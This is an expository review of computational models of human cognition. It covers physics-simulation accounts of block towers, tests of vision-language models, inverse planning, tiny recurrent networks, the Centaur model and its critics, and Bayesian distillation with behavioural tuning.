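The second question names the cannonball, so everyone simulates it. Take a sphere directly above the hole, with *h* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05 (figures invented for the example). The probability of a hit followed by the grass is 0.72. Someone who always simulates the cannonball gives the grass alone a slightly higher probability, 0.73, and so makes no error. If *s* is 0.87, the average for the grass alone falls to 0.64, and the conjunction looks more likely than the grass alone.

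The model also predicts where the error should disappear. If the sphere starts above the grass on the far side of the hole, it will land on the grass whether or not anything hits it, so forgetting the cannonball should cause little error. Bass and colleagues tested 60 new people on 15 scenes that varied the sphere's starting point and the cannonball's path. Across all scenes, people rated the conjunction 5.9 points lower than the single event, as they should, but in the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9.0 points higher. With *s* fitted at 0.87, the model's predicted differences correlated with people's at 0.91.

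That is a good defence against this objection, because Bass and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and the pattern across scenes could easily have come out otherwise. But the correlation makes the fit look closer than it was. The model's predictions were typically off by 13 points, which is more than the size of the error it was meant to explain, and people also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted almost none. The values of *h*, *a* and *b* came from the participants' own ratings, so the experiment tested how people combine those probabilities, not whether a physics engine produced them. Bass and colleagues also tested only the cannonball scenes. In the motionless tower, every block affects whether the tower stands, so it is harder to say what people would have left out.

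The reply also changes the theory. A mind that simulates only what seems relevant needs a way to decide what is relevant, and the model represents that decision with a single number. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues raise a similar problem about rules of thumb, which Battaglia and colleagues already thought people might use when simulation would take too long. If people sometimes simulate and sometimes use rules of thumb, a complete theory has to predict when they do each.

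### Do AI systems judge physical scenes as people do?

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) writes that the simulation model captured people's judgments with an accuracy "that has yet to be matched by AI systems". He also describes later work in which the same approach predicted people's judgments about blocks they had only read about. His main evidence about AI is a study of vision-language models (language models that also accept images), published in a journal in January 2025.

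*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 on experiments designed for people. The first experiment used 100 photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks. All but the two largest models, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, had trouble even listing the colours of the blocks in order. Only GPT-4V judged the towers' stability significantly better than chance, and only its answers were related to people's. Its answers accounted for 7% of the variation in people's judgments, compared with 35% for the average human answer. People were right only 65.6% of the time.

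In the causal tasks, models judged what would have happened if something had been different. In one, they estimated how many red blocks would fall from a pile without the gray block that supported part of it. GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to people's accuracy. But when asked how responsible the gray block was for the pile's stability, Claude 3 Opus and Fuyu answered 100 for every picture, while Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50. In another task, one ball knocked into a second, and models judged whether the second would have gone through a gate if the first had not been there. GPT-4V answered 100 every time. Fuyu, a much smaller model, did best. Its answers accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers, while other people's answers accounted for 70%.

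These results are strong evidence about those five models but weak evidence about current ones. Claude 3 Opus could use at most six tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, and GPT-4V could use only one when it ran through OpenAI's programming interface. Neither could reason step by step before answering, as later models routinely do. In the experiments, tiny changes to the wording of a question could also affect the answers.

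Newer studies test better models, but they mostly measure how often the models are right rather than whether they make the same mistakes as people. *PhysicsMind* (2026), for example, tested models on questions about balance, levers and inertia. GPT-5 was right 70% of the time on balance and levers, and o4-mini was right 85% of the time on inertia, while the weakest models were near the 25% expected from guessing.

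In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn about block towers by trial and error, as children seem to. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small vision-language model, in two ways. One version proposed moves and received a reward based on how stable the result was. The other saw examples of correct answers. Both became excellent at the tasks they practised. On stability judgments, the first was right 94% of the time and the second 97%.

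Neither version transferred its skill reliably. After training to slide a misplaced top block back to the centre of a tower, both scored almost exactly 20 out of 20. When the block lay on the floor beside the tower, and they again had to give the sideways distance to the centre, both scored slightly below zero. Some skills did carry over. The trial-and-error version trained to centre the top block judged stability correctly 79% of the time. The models' internal activity also contained a good deal of information about stability, but they failed to use it on new tasks. By contrast, the simulation model could move from towers to bumped tables, although its developers had to change the force and the method of counting.

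*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can be about as accurate as people without resembling them in its judgments. The study tested three vision networks on 1,200 short videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding, each of which about 100 people had also judged. The task was to predict whether two particular objects would touch. The best network, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, and people 74.2%. Yet the majority answers of the network and of people differed on 26.4% of the videos, while those of two randomly chosen halves of the human group differed on 4.8%.

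If two judges had those accuracies and made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 39% of the videos, so V-JEPA2 shared some of people's difficulties. But it did 11.8 points better than people on scenes with linked objects and 10.5 points worse on rows of dominoes, where one event leads to another. Li and colleagues also found that features of what happened after the video stopped predicted the disagreements better than features of what it showed. They take this to mean that the networks relied on visible regularities and did not simulate the future. This correlation fits their explanation but does not identify the process inside either the network or the person.

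These tests therefore neither refute nor confirm Tenenbaum's claim. No study here gave a leading 2026 model the original towers and tables and compared its answers with people's. A fair test would also have to give both systems the same information, since the simulation model received the positions of the blocks and the vision-language models received only pictures. The claim is about similarity to people rather than accuracy, and people misjudged a third of the towers. An engineer who wants a robot to stack boxes safely would prefer a system that correctly judges the precariously balanced tower, even though that system would match people less well.

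AI developers may be able to combine simulation with other methods. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that decides whether a physical question needs a simulated video or only step-by-step reasoning in words. The small model also works with much larger models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The paper draws on the theory that people make the same trade-off, a decision that the partial-simulation account does not explain.

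### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Bayesian modellers explain judgments about other people in a similar way, with a planner in place of the physics engine. A planner starts from what someone wants and believes and works out what that person should do. Inverse planning starts from what the person did and uses Bayes' rule to work out which wants and beliefs would make it sensible:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

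Suppose a woman is walking through a city laid out in square blocks. A café is four blocks north and two east of her, and a library is four blocks north and two west. At each corner she can go in any of four directions, and an observer assumes that she is four times as likely to choose any given direction that takes her closer to her goal as any given direction that takes her further away. If she wants the café, north and east have a probability of 0.4 each, and south and west 0.1 each. If she wants the library, north and west have a probability of 0.4 each, and south and east 0.1 each.

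| What she does | Likelihood if café | Likelihood if library | Probability of café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Walks a block north | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Then a block east | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Then another block east | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

The observer learns nothing from the first step, because it makes equal sense for both goals. If the observer knew that she goes to the library three times out of four, the probability of the café would be only 0.57 after the first step east and 0.84 after the second step east.

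An observer can use the same calculation to infer beliefs. Suppose that she is equally likely to prefer the café or the library, and equally likely to think the café is open or closed, and that she heads for the café only if she both prefers it and thinks it is open. She steps east with probability 0.4 under that combination and 0.1 under each of the other three. After one step east, the probability that she both prefers the café and thinks it is open rises from 0.25 to 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The probability that she thinks it is open rises from 0.50 to 0.71. An observer who can see a "closed" sign on the door would conclude that she is probably mistaken, but could still think that she wants coffee.

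The observer's conclusion depends heavily on how sensible the observer assumes people to be. If the woman were 100 times as likely to step towards her goal as away from it, a single step east would raise the probability that she is heading for the café from 0.50 to 0.99. If she walked at random, the probability would stay at 0.50. A modeller should therefore fix this setting, like a prior, before testing the model.

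Schulze Buschoff and colleagues included two tasks of this kind in the 2025 article. In one, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to pick up packages, and the observer judges how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut values each package. Suppose the direct route is four steps through purple ground and the detour is seven steps through pink. If the astronaut plans well and takes the detour, each purple step must be more than 1.75 (7/4) times as tiring as a pink one.

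Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that the models' answers were only weakly related to people's, accounting for at most 4% of the variation for the terrains and 11% for the packages. In the other task, a red figure tries to reach a star while a blue one pushes or pulls boxes, and the question is whether blue is trying to help or hinder red. A planner can handle this by giving blue a goal that depends on red's. People agreed closely with one another, and their answers accounted for 86% of the variation. Among the models whose ratings went in the same direction as people's, Otter came closest, at 4%, while Claude 3 Opus's ratings tended to go the opposite way. Poor vision may explain part of the failure, because the pictures were still images of abstract figures and even GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus had trouble counting the one to three boxes in the scene.

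The study also mentions text-based tests in which GPT-4 made inferences about people's minds in a similar pattern to humans, though less reliably, while the other language models had difficulty. Using text removes the problem of vision but makes it more likely that a model has read similar stories in training.

Neither result shows that people use inverse planning. Someone could judge how hard a terrain is to cross by a shortcut, such as how long the astronaut spends in it, and would often reach the same answer. The two methods give different answers when the astronaut's other routes are bad. If an astronaut crossed four steps of purple ground to avoid a 20-step detour over pink ground, the choice would show only that a purple step is less than five times as hard as a pink one. An observer using the shortcut would call the purple ground easy, while one using inverse planning would remain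 unsure.

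## Neural networks fitted to large collections of human choices

The models of falling towers and of other people's goals start from a theorist's idea of how people think. Researchers can instead train a network directly on records of people's choices. If the network predicts new choices better than existing theories do, the theories may be missing something about people. But its predictions may also rely on patterns in the records that have little to do with reasoning, and most criticism of this work is about that possibility.

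### Gambles and rewards

Suppose someone can have 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, yet people often take the sure 3. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains this partly by assuming that each extra point matters less than the one before. If a prize's value were the square root of its points, the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the sure prize 1.73. The theory also allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. A typical version has fewer than ten adjustable parameters, so it can produce only certain patterns of choice.

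A network has no such restriction, but it needs far more data. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson et al., 2021) is the source of choices13k, a large collection of choices between gambles. Later researchers have used it to compare prospect theory with networks, including the largest network in this section.

Networks fitted to choices can also be very small. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used recurrent networks that often had only one to four units. These networks predicted individual behaviour better than classical models did across six reward-learning tasks and eight sets of data from people and animals.

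It is easier to see how so few units could be enough by looking at what the classical models do. The Rescorla–Wagner model keeps an estimate, *V*, of what an option pays, and moves it part of the way towards each reward, *r*:

new *V* = *V* + α × (*r* − *V*) = (1 − α) × *V* + α × *r*

A single recurrent unit can do the same if it weights its own previous activity by 1 − α and the reward by α.

A Bayesian learner may also need to track only one number. Suppose one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the learner does not know which is which. Its belief that the chosen option is the better one starts at 0.50, rises to 0.80 after one reward and 0.94 after a second, and falls back to 0.80 if the third choice goes unrewarded. The first reward closes 60% of the gap between the belief and 1, but the failure closes only 15% of the gap between the belief and 0. A Rescorla–Wagner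 learner with a fixed α would close the same share of the gap every time.

Researchers using a tiny network don't have to choose either rule in advance, because training determines how the few numbers in the network's state change after each choice and reward. They can then plot those changes. Ji-An and colleagues found that learning rates depended on the network's current state and that some rewards made a subject more indifferent between the options. They note that the networks can represent Bayesian inference as well as ordinary reward learning, so a tiny network's better fit does not show that Bayesian models in general are wrong. The networks have more free parameters than the classical models. To fit people who had made only a few hundred choices, Ji-An and colleagues used data from many participants and distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's predictions.

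### How Centaur turns an experiment into text

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model intended to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. A tiny network, by contrast, learns one task. Centaur is built from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights Meta had released.

They first built a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They selected experiments that had public records of every trial and could be put into words without losing much information, then wrote transcripts by hand, each covering one participant's whole session. In a slot-machine task, for example, the transcript starts with the instructions to choose repeatedly between machines B and C and win as many points as possible. It then records that the participant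 pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing, and so on. Special brackets mark every key the participant pressed.

To predict the third choice, Centaur receives the instructions, the first two choices and their outcomes, and the opening bracket of the third. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and its error is the log-loss for the key the person pressed. The input for the fourth prediction also includes the person's third choice and its outcome. During training, only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so Centaur was not trained to predict the instructions.

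Binz and colleagues did not change Llama's own weights. They added a small correction to each layer. If *X* is the input to a layer and *W* its original weights, the output becomes

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are two narrow tables of new weights and α sets the size of the correction. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million weights, but a correction of the width they used, 8, needs only 128,000. In total the new weights amount to 0.15% of the original model's. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and went through the data once, because longer training led to overfitting.

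Since the loss is the log-loss, the best possible prediction is again a posterior predictive, here for the participant's next key press. An ideal Centaur would weigh hypotheses about the person, such as whether they tend to repeat choices or to explore. The preprint of *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a rational system because earlier work had found that in-context learning implicitly carries out Bayesian inference. As with other language models, this is plausible but would need testing on Centaur itself. Even if it were true, rationally predicting a person's next key press is different from reasoning about the task as that person does.

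### Scores on new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur's average loss per response was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama, which lacked this training, and 0.56 for a set of specialized cognitive models. These losses mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 to the responses people gave. The original Llama was almost as good on average as the specialized models. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning or following instructions did no better than the original, so Centaur's improvement came from training on human choices, not from fine-tuning in general.

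Scores differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The preprint lists scores for 40 of the tasks, and the table below gives nine of these. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Specialized model | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles (choices13k) | Prospect theory | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Two-step task | Mixture of planning and habit | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
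| Digit span | Response rates for each correct answer | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Structured bandit | Gaussian process (Bayesian) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| Spatially correlated bandit | Gaussian process (Bayesian) | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.76 |
| Odd one out of three objects | Learned features of each object | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Horizon task | Rescorla–Wagner | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Grammar judgment | Response rates for each trial | 1.44 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
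| Probabilistic reasoning | None | 2.37 | 2.64 | – |

The preprint's table combines studies of the same task and compares Centaur with a specialized model on 32 of its 40 tasks. Centaur had the better score on 30 of those 32, although Binz and colleagues mention only one exception in the text. These results support a smaller claim than the one both critics and supporters have repeated, that Centaur won in 159 of 160 experiments.

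### Which rivals were Bayesian

Only one of the 14 specialized models is clearly Bayesian. It applies to bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The model uses a Gaussian process, a method that starts with a prior over possible payoff patterns and updates it after each reward. For each option, the Gaussian process gives an expected payoff, *m*, and a measure of uncertainty, *s*. The model favours options with a high *m* + *k* × *s*, where *k* is how much the learner values exploring. If one option has an expected payoff of 50 and an uncertainty of 5, and another has 45 and 20, their scores with *k* = 0.5 are 52.5 and 55, so the learner prefers the second.

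Centaur easily beat this model on both tasks where Binz and colleagues used it, but so did Llama without any training on human choices. These results are evidence against using this Gaussian process model, with one set of parameters for everybody, to predict individual choices. We can infer little from them about the Bayesian models in earlier sections, because none of the 14 competing models was a probabilistic program like the tug-of-war model. The probabilistic reasoning task had no competing model, although a Bayesian one would have been the obvious choice.

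Some of the other models compared with Centaur were weak. For digit span and five other tasks, the specialized model recorded only how often people gave each response when a particular response was correct. It could not represent the fact that long lists of digits are harder to remember than short ones, so Centaur's large lead on digit span doesn't show that it outperforms a theory of memory. On grammar judgments, the model that outperformed Centaur was little more than a table of how often people gave each answer on each trial.

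The comparison also favoured Centaur because each specialized model had to use the same settings for all participants, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices. On choices13k and on a task with choices between sooner and later rewards, Centaur scored well above the estimated noise ceiling, which is possible because the usual estimate treats each response separately and ignores patterns across a person's answers. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialized models and reached about half the ceiling. This gives some idea of how much access to earlier choices mattered.

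On those two tasks, Centaur's lead seems to come from having access to the participant's earlier answers rather than from a better account of how people weigh money, risk or delay. The check may be slightly unfair to Centaur, since a prompt without any history is unlike the ones in its training. The check is still worth repeating on every task that allows it, and fitting the specialized models to each person's earlier choices would make the comparison fairer to those models.

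### Changed stories, changed tasks and new domains

Predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments is one of the easier held-out tests. Binz and colleagues also tested their model on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101.

| What changed | Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
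| Task structure | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logic questions from a law-school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first test used the two-step task. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other one, and then asks an alien there for treasure. In the new version, carpets replace the spaceships. Centaur's loss was almost the same as the 0.50 it had with spaceships. We would expect this result from a model that understands both stories, but also from one that uses only the sequence of choices and rewards.

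The second test added a third option to the horizon task. The specialized model did badly, with a score not far below the 1.10 that random guessing would give, but its settings came from the two-option version. Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contains no three-option bandits, but it does contain bandits with two options and with more than three.

The most demanding change was to logical reasoning, because Binz and colleagues had kept all studies of it out of Psych-101. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama did, which shows that training on other choices helps. But they could not find a sensible specialized model to compare it with, so we can't judge from this result how good its predictions are. Centaur also clearly beat Llama on five of six other kinds of experiment outside the training data, and the difference on the sixth could have been due to chance.

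Binz and colleagues also tried to predict brain activity from the models' internal activity. In scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Centaur gave better predictions than Llama. Its predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press keys. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts the choice. It is therefore weak evidence that Centaur and the brain reach the choice in a similar way. When people in a scanner read unrelated sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was only about 0.007 in correlation.

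### Letting Centaur make its own choices

In the tests described so far, Centaur predicted each choice using a real person's history. Binz and colleagues also had it do three tasks alone, with its own choices fed back as input. In the horizon task, it averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, as with people, some simulated participants mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded, others considered which ship usually reached which planet, and others mixed the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning that the second pattern suggests.

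In the third task, Centaur had to predict another player's moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other player was human but 35% when it was an artificial agent with matching statistics. People also find the artificial agent harder to predict, so Centaur's lower accuracy there counts as evidence that it resembles them. A general-purpose pattern finder might have predicted both equally well.

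Namazova and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion using different tasks and measures. Their first task was to choose between two options whose payoff rates swap without warning, here after 50 trials. Centaur predicted human choices better than Llama, but when the models made their own choices, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap and Llama adapted more appropriately. In some runs Centaur stayed with the first option to the end, and in others it seemed to switch back and forth at random.

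The "participant" in that task was a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, so the scores do not directly measure resemblance to people. This matters more for the comparison of predictions than for the failure to switch, because people and animals change their choices several trials after such a swap, and a model that sometimes never changes represents neither well.

The second task was the horizon task, this time with human data. Participants first make four choices as instructed and then have either one or six free choices. With six left, people more often try an option that looks worse so far, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialized model did, but its own choices did not show this effect and did not improve over the six trials as people's did. The conflict with Binz and colleagues' result may come from what each group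 measured. Binz and colleagues compared total points and a fitted measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked for the difference between short and long horizons that the task was designed to reveal. The second measure is more informative here, because totals can be similar even when the effect is missing.

The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and have to notice from feedback when the rule changes. A specialized model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and also behaved more like people. Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

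A model that perfectly predicted each choice from everything before it would also simulate whole sessions perfectly, because the probability of a session is the product of those predicted probabilities. Centaur's failures when it runs alone therefore show that its forecasts must be wrong for some histories, even though its average score is good. An average can easily hide such errors. Suppose a person makes one decisive switch in 100 trials, and a model gives it a probability of 0.05 when the right figure is 0.5. The error adds 2.3 to the total loss but only 0.023 to the average loss per trial, which is small compared with Centaur's average lead of 0.13 over the specialized models. When the model runs alone, the same error can keep it on the wrong option for a long time.

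Namazova and colleagues tested only three tasks. They thank Binz for advice on using Centaur, so a basic mistake in running it probably doesn't explain the failures. Their results are a good reason not to use Centaur in place of participants when planning a new experiment, which is one of the uses that Binz and colleagues propose. Centaur has still succeeded at predicting a person's next choice when given their earlier ones.

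### False and missing instructions

Wei Liu and Nai Ding, of Zhejiang University, asked whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they took the four tasks on which Centaur had best captured human behaviour and altered the input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's key presses.
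- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J, whatever else the text contained.

Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the tasks should do no better than chance without instructions or with only the key presses, and should always answer J when given the false instructions. But Centaur beat the specialized cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the false ones, and on two of the four with only the key presses. Its predictions were significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it was making some use of the removed text. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

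The condition with only key presses is the most convincing. A string of letters doesn't reveal what the gambles or rewards were, so Centaur must have been predicting from habits in the sequence. Evidently, a model can beat the specialized models on those two tasks without any information about the tasks. This is as much a criticism of the comparison as of Centaur, because a specialized model that accounted well for repetition might have predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

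Removing only the instructions is a weaker test, because a reader can work out most of a slot-machine task from a transcript in which someone presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. Liu and Ding recognize that Centaur might infer the missing instructions, so they added the false ones.

But the test with false instructions is flawed too, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcripts still contained the choices of people who were never told to press J. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that participants will obey and press J 99 times in 100, and otherwise expects J half the time. After two presses of another key, the forecaster's belief in obedience should fall to about 4%. Even a model that interprets instructions very well would therefore soon ignore them and predict from the previous choices. A better test would examine Centaur's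 first prediction, before any choices contradict the instructions, or give the same instructions to real people and check whether Centaur predicts the change in their behaviour.

Liu and Ding say that their results do not invalidate the general approach, but that researchers should validate such models on unusual inputs. Their evidence supports that advice well. It is also a reason to give the magic-carpet result less weight, because a model that can do well without any story would naturally cope with a new one.

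### Remembering 256 digits

Bowers and colleagues, who had criticized the testing of vision networks, tried Centaur on tasks where people have obvious limits. A *Science* news story (2025), quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. Bowers concluded that Centaur cannot be trusted to generalize beyond its training data.

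The memory result is the more serious of the two. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, and Centaur predicted new participants' answers on it fairly well. But nothing in Centaur makes it forget, because the digits stay in its input and it can copy them. It has to learn from examples at what length people fail, and it may not extend this to much longer lists. A theory of memory with a limited store would predict failure at 256 digits without data on lists that long. A model based on such a theory could therefore be much safer to use on a new question, even if its average scores were worse.

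The reaction times are harder to interpret because Centaur's answer is text, and writing "1 millisecond" does not mean it responded that quickly. Binz and colleagues had instead predicted response times from Centaur's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread probability over the possible responses, on the principle that people take longer when they are more uncertain. A statistical model using this measure explained 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama. Bowers's result is evidence that Centaur will output an impossibly fast response time when the prompt requests one, but it does not undermine the prediction of response times from uncertainty.

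Bowers's result also seems to conflict with Liu and Ding's criticism. In Liu and Ding's test, Centaur ignored an instruction it was supposed to follow. In Bowers's, it followed one it should have been unable to carry out, whereas a person would be limited by memory and muscles in either test. The two results are compatible if Centaur produces whatever best continues the text, which sometimes means following an instruction and sometimes means following the record of earlier choices.

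*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the model has never been severely tested and lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls the approach a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Whether a model predicts well is a separate question from how much its predictions can explain.

### Using the data without Centaur

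Even the critical paper *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing language models. The dataset has gaps that affect any model trained on it. Its participants come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, it rarely includes their age or personality, and it leaves out experiments that depend on pictures or sounds. Binz and colleagues have opened a public repository for a successor, Psych-201, and want to add experiments on language and social behaviour as well as information about individual participants.

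Psych-101 is public, and its test portion is available on request, so Bayesian modellers do not have to wait for its successor. They could write models for the tasks where Centaur was not compared with a specialized model, beginning with probabilistic reasoning, and fit them to each person's earlier choices. Until someone does this, Centaur's scores cannot show whether it can predict choices better than a good Bayesian model with the same information about the participant.

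## Networks trained first on a Bayesian model and then on people

Centaur began as a language model trained on text that no psychologist chose, so it is hard to say why it predicts people well. In an August 2026 preprint, Lake and colleagues took a more controlled approach to the number game and three other tasks. Their network starts with random weights, learns to imitate a Bayesian model, and then learns from people's answers. They call the method Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning.

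A similar method had already worked for choices between gambles. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) wanted to use neural networks on datasets far too small to train them. They first trained a network to copy the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST on about 100,000 invented problems, then adjusted it slightly on people's real choices. On one of their two test datasets, which had only 90 problems, ordinary machine learning did worse than BEAST when given only the raw descriptions of the gambles, while the pretrained network beat the best earlier results. BEAST combines a gamble's expected value with several human biases and is not a Bayesian model, so the method can also work with other kinds of theory.

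### The recipe

Lake and colleagues build each network in five steps:

1. Choose a Bayesian model of the task, with its hypotheses, prior and likelihood.
2. Draw between 100,000 and 1,000,000 artificial tasks from that model, in the same way as for meta-learning.
3. Train a transformer with 30 million weights on these tasks, so that its answers approach the posterior predictive.
4. Continue the training on human responses. If a participant saw 60, 80, 10 and 30 and said that 20 did not fit, "no" now counts as the right answer.
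5. Test the network on separate validation data every 100 training steps, and keep the version that predicts those data best.

The last step determines how far the network moves away from the Bayesian model. If people answered exactly as that model predicts, more training would not improve the validation score, and the final network would stay close to the Bayesian model. The fourth step does not require the network to keep the original prior or likelihood, or even to follow Bayes' rule.

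### What each stage adds

Lake and colleagues also trained two control networks, one only to imitate the Bayesian model and the other only on data from people. If the full network beats the first control, the human data contain something predictable that the Bayesian model misses. If it beats the second, the human data were not enough by themselves. All three networks have the same basic architecture, so size cannot explain the differences, as it might when Centaur beats a model with ten parameters.

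The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out human responses. Scores closer to zero are better, but scores in different columns cannot be compared because the columns cover different numbers of responses.

| Model | Number game | Logical concepts | Shepard concepts | Instruction learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | −79,023.3 | −5,554.4 | none |
| Network trained only on the Bayesian model | −31,435.7 | −77,249.9 | −5,601.1 | −466.4 |
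| Network trained only on people | −31,465.2 | −106,926.3 | −5,924.7 | −1,653.6 |
| Network trained on both | −28,157.9 | −69,423.8 | −5,260.8 | −343.6 |

Instruction learning has no separate Bayesian score because Lake and colleagues did not write a program to approximate the posterior for that task. They relied on the imitating network instead.

In the number game, the first three scores are within 133 points of one another, and the network trained in both stages scores over 3,000 points higher than any of them. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) collected the responses, 272,700 in total, for *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*. If the responses are spread evenly over the 255 sets of examples, the held-out sets contain about 54,500 of them, and guessing would score about −37,800. On that estimate, the Bayesian model scores about 6,500 points better than guessing,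 and the two-stage network about 9,600 points better.

The logical concepts are harder. People saw groups of one to five objects of different shapes, colours and sizes, and decided which objects were "wudsy". After each group they learned the right answers, which stayed on the screen. Some rules for what was wudsy concerned each object by itself, such as "blue or a circle", while others depended on the rest of the group, such as "the largest blue object". People were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for always saying "no".

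The Bayesian score for this task comes from the best of 21 models that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman tested in 2016. That model treated about half of the labels as random noise. Lake and colleagues removed the noise and simplified the prior before training their network, which explains how a network trained to imitate a Bayesian model could outscore the published one. Training on human data then improved the network's predictions of people's answers by another 7,826 points, but its accuracy on the task stayed at 69%.

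For the Shepard concepts, named after the psychologist Roger Shepard, people sort eight objects into two categories. Type I rules depend on one feature. Type II rules depend on a combination of two, such as black triangles and white circles, and Types III and IV add exceptions to a one-feature rule. Lake and colleagues used responses from 48 people aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87. Unlike the Bayesian model and its imitator, the two-stage network received each participant's age group and stage of practice, so some of its lead must come from that information.

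The two-stage network's learning curves on this task correlated with people's at 0.938, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a difference in overall accuracy, and the network was too accurate. It got 86.9% right when simulating younger adults, who got 78.6%, and 77.7% when simulating older adults, who got 65.9%.

For instruction learning, Lake and Baroni had earlier written human-like mistakes into the training data by hand. The new network had to learn such mistakes from 166 people who had learned eight other invented languages. It predicted the original participants' answers slightly better than the hand-designed network, scoring −343.6 against −349.2. It learned the human tendency to give one circle per word but overdid it, making this mistake in 44.4% of its errors, compared with 24.4% of people's and 10.4% of the pure imitator's. On the word that reverses the order of its neighbours,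 it also learned the human tendency to keep the original order, but did so less often than people, in 7.0% of its errors compared with 23.3% of theirs and none of the imitator's.

### A Bayesian model with half a million settings

The Bayesian model may do worse on the number game only because it has so few adjustable settings. Lake and colleagues could test this because their Bayesian model is equivalent to a small neural network. The network has one unit for each of the 5,084 hypotheses. Each unit adds the logarithm of its hypothesis's prior to the logarithms of the likelihoods of the numbers seen so far. The network then exponentiates each total and divides each result by the sum of the results, which is Bayes' rule. For "multiples of 10", with a prior of 0.30 and the single example 60, the total is ln 0.30 + ln 0.10 = −3.51, and exponentiating gives 0.030, the same product as in the earlier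 table.

Training on human responses can therefore adjust the priors and likelihoods in the same way as it adjusts a network's weights.

| Model of the number game | Log-likelihood | Correlation with people | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with fitted priors | −31,419.3 | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with fitted priors and likelihoods | −28,736.7 | 0.78 | 0.166 |
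| Network trained only on the Bayesian model | −31,435.7 | 0.65 | 0.307 |
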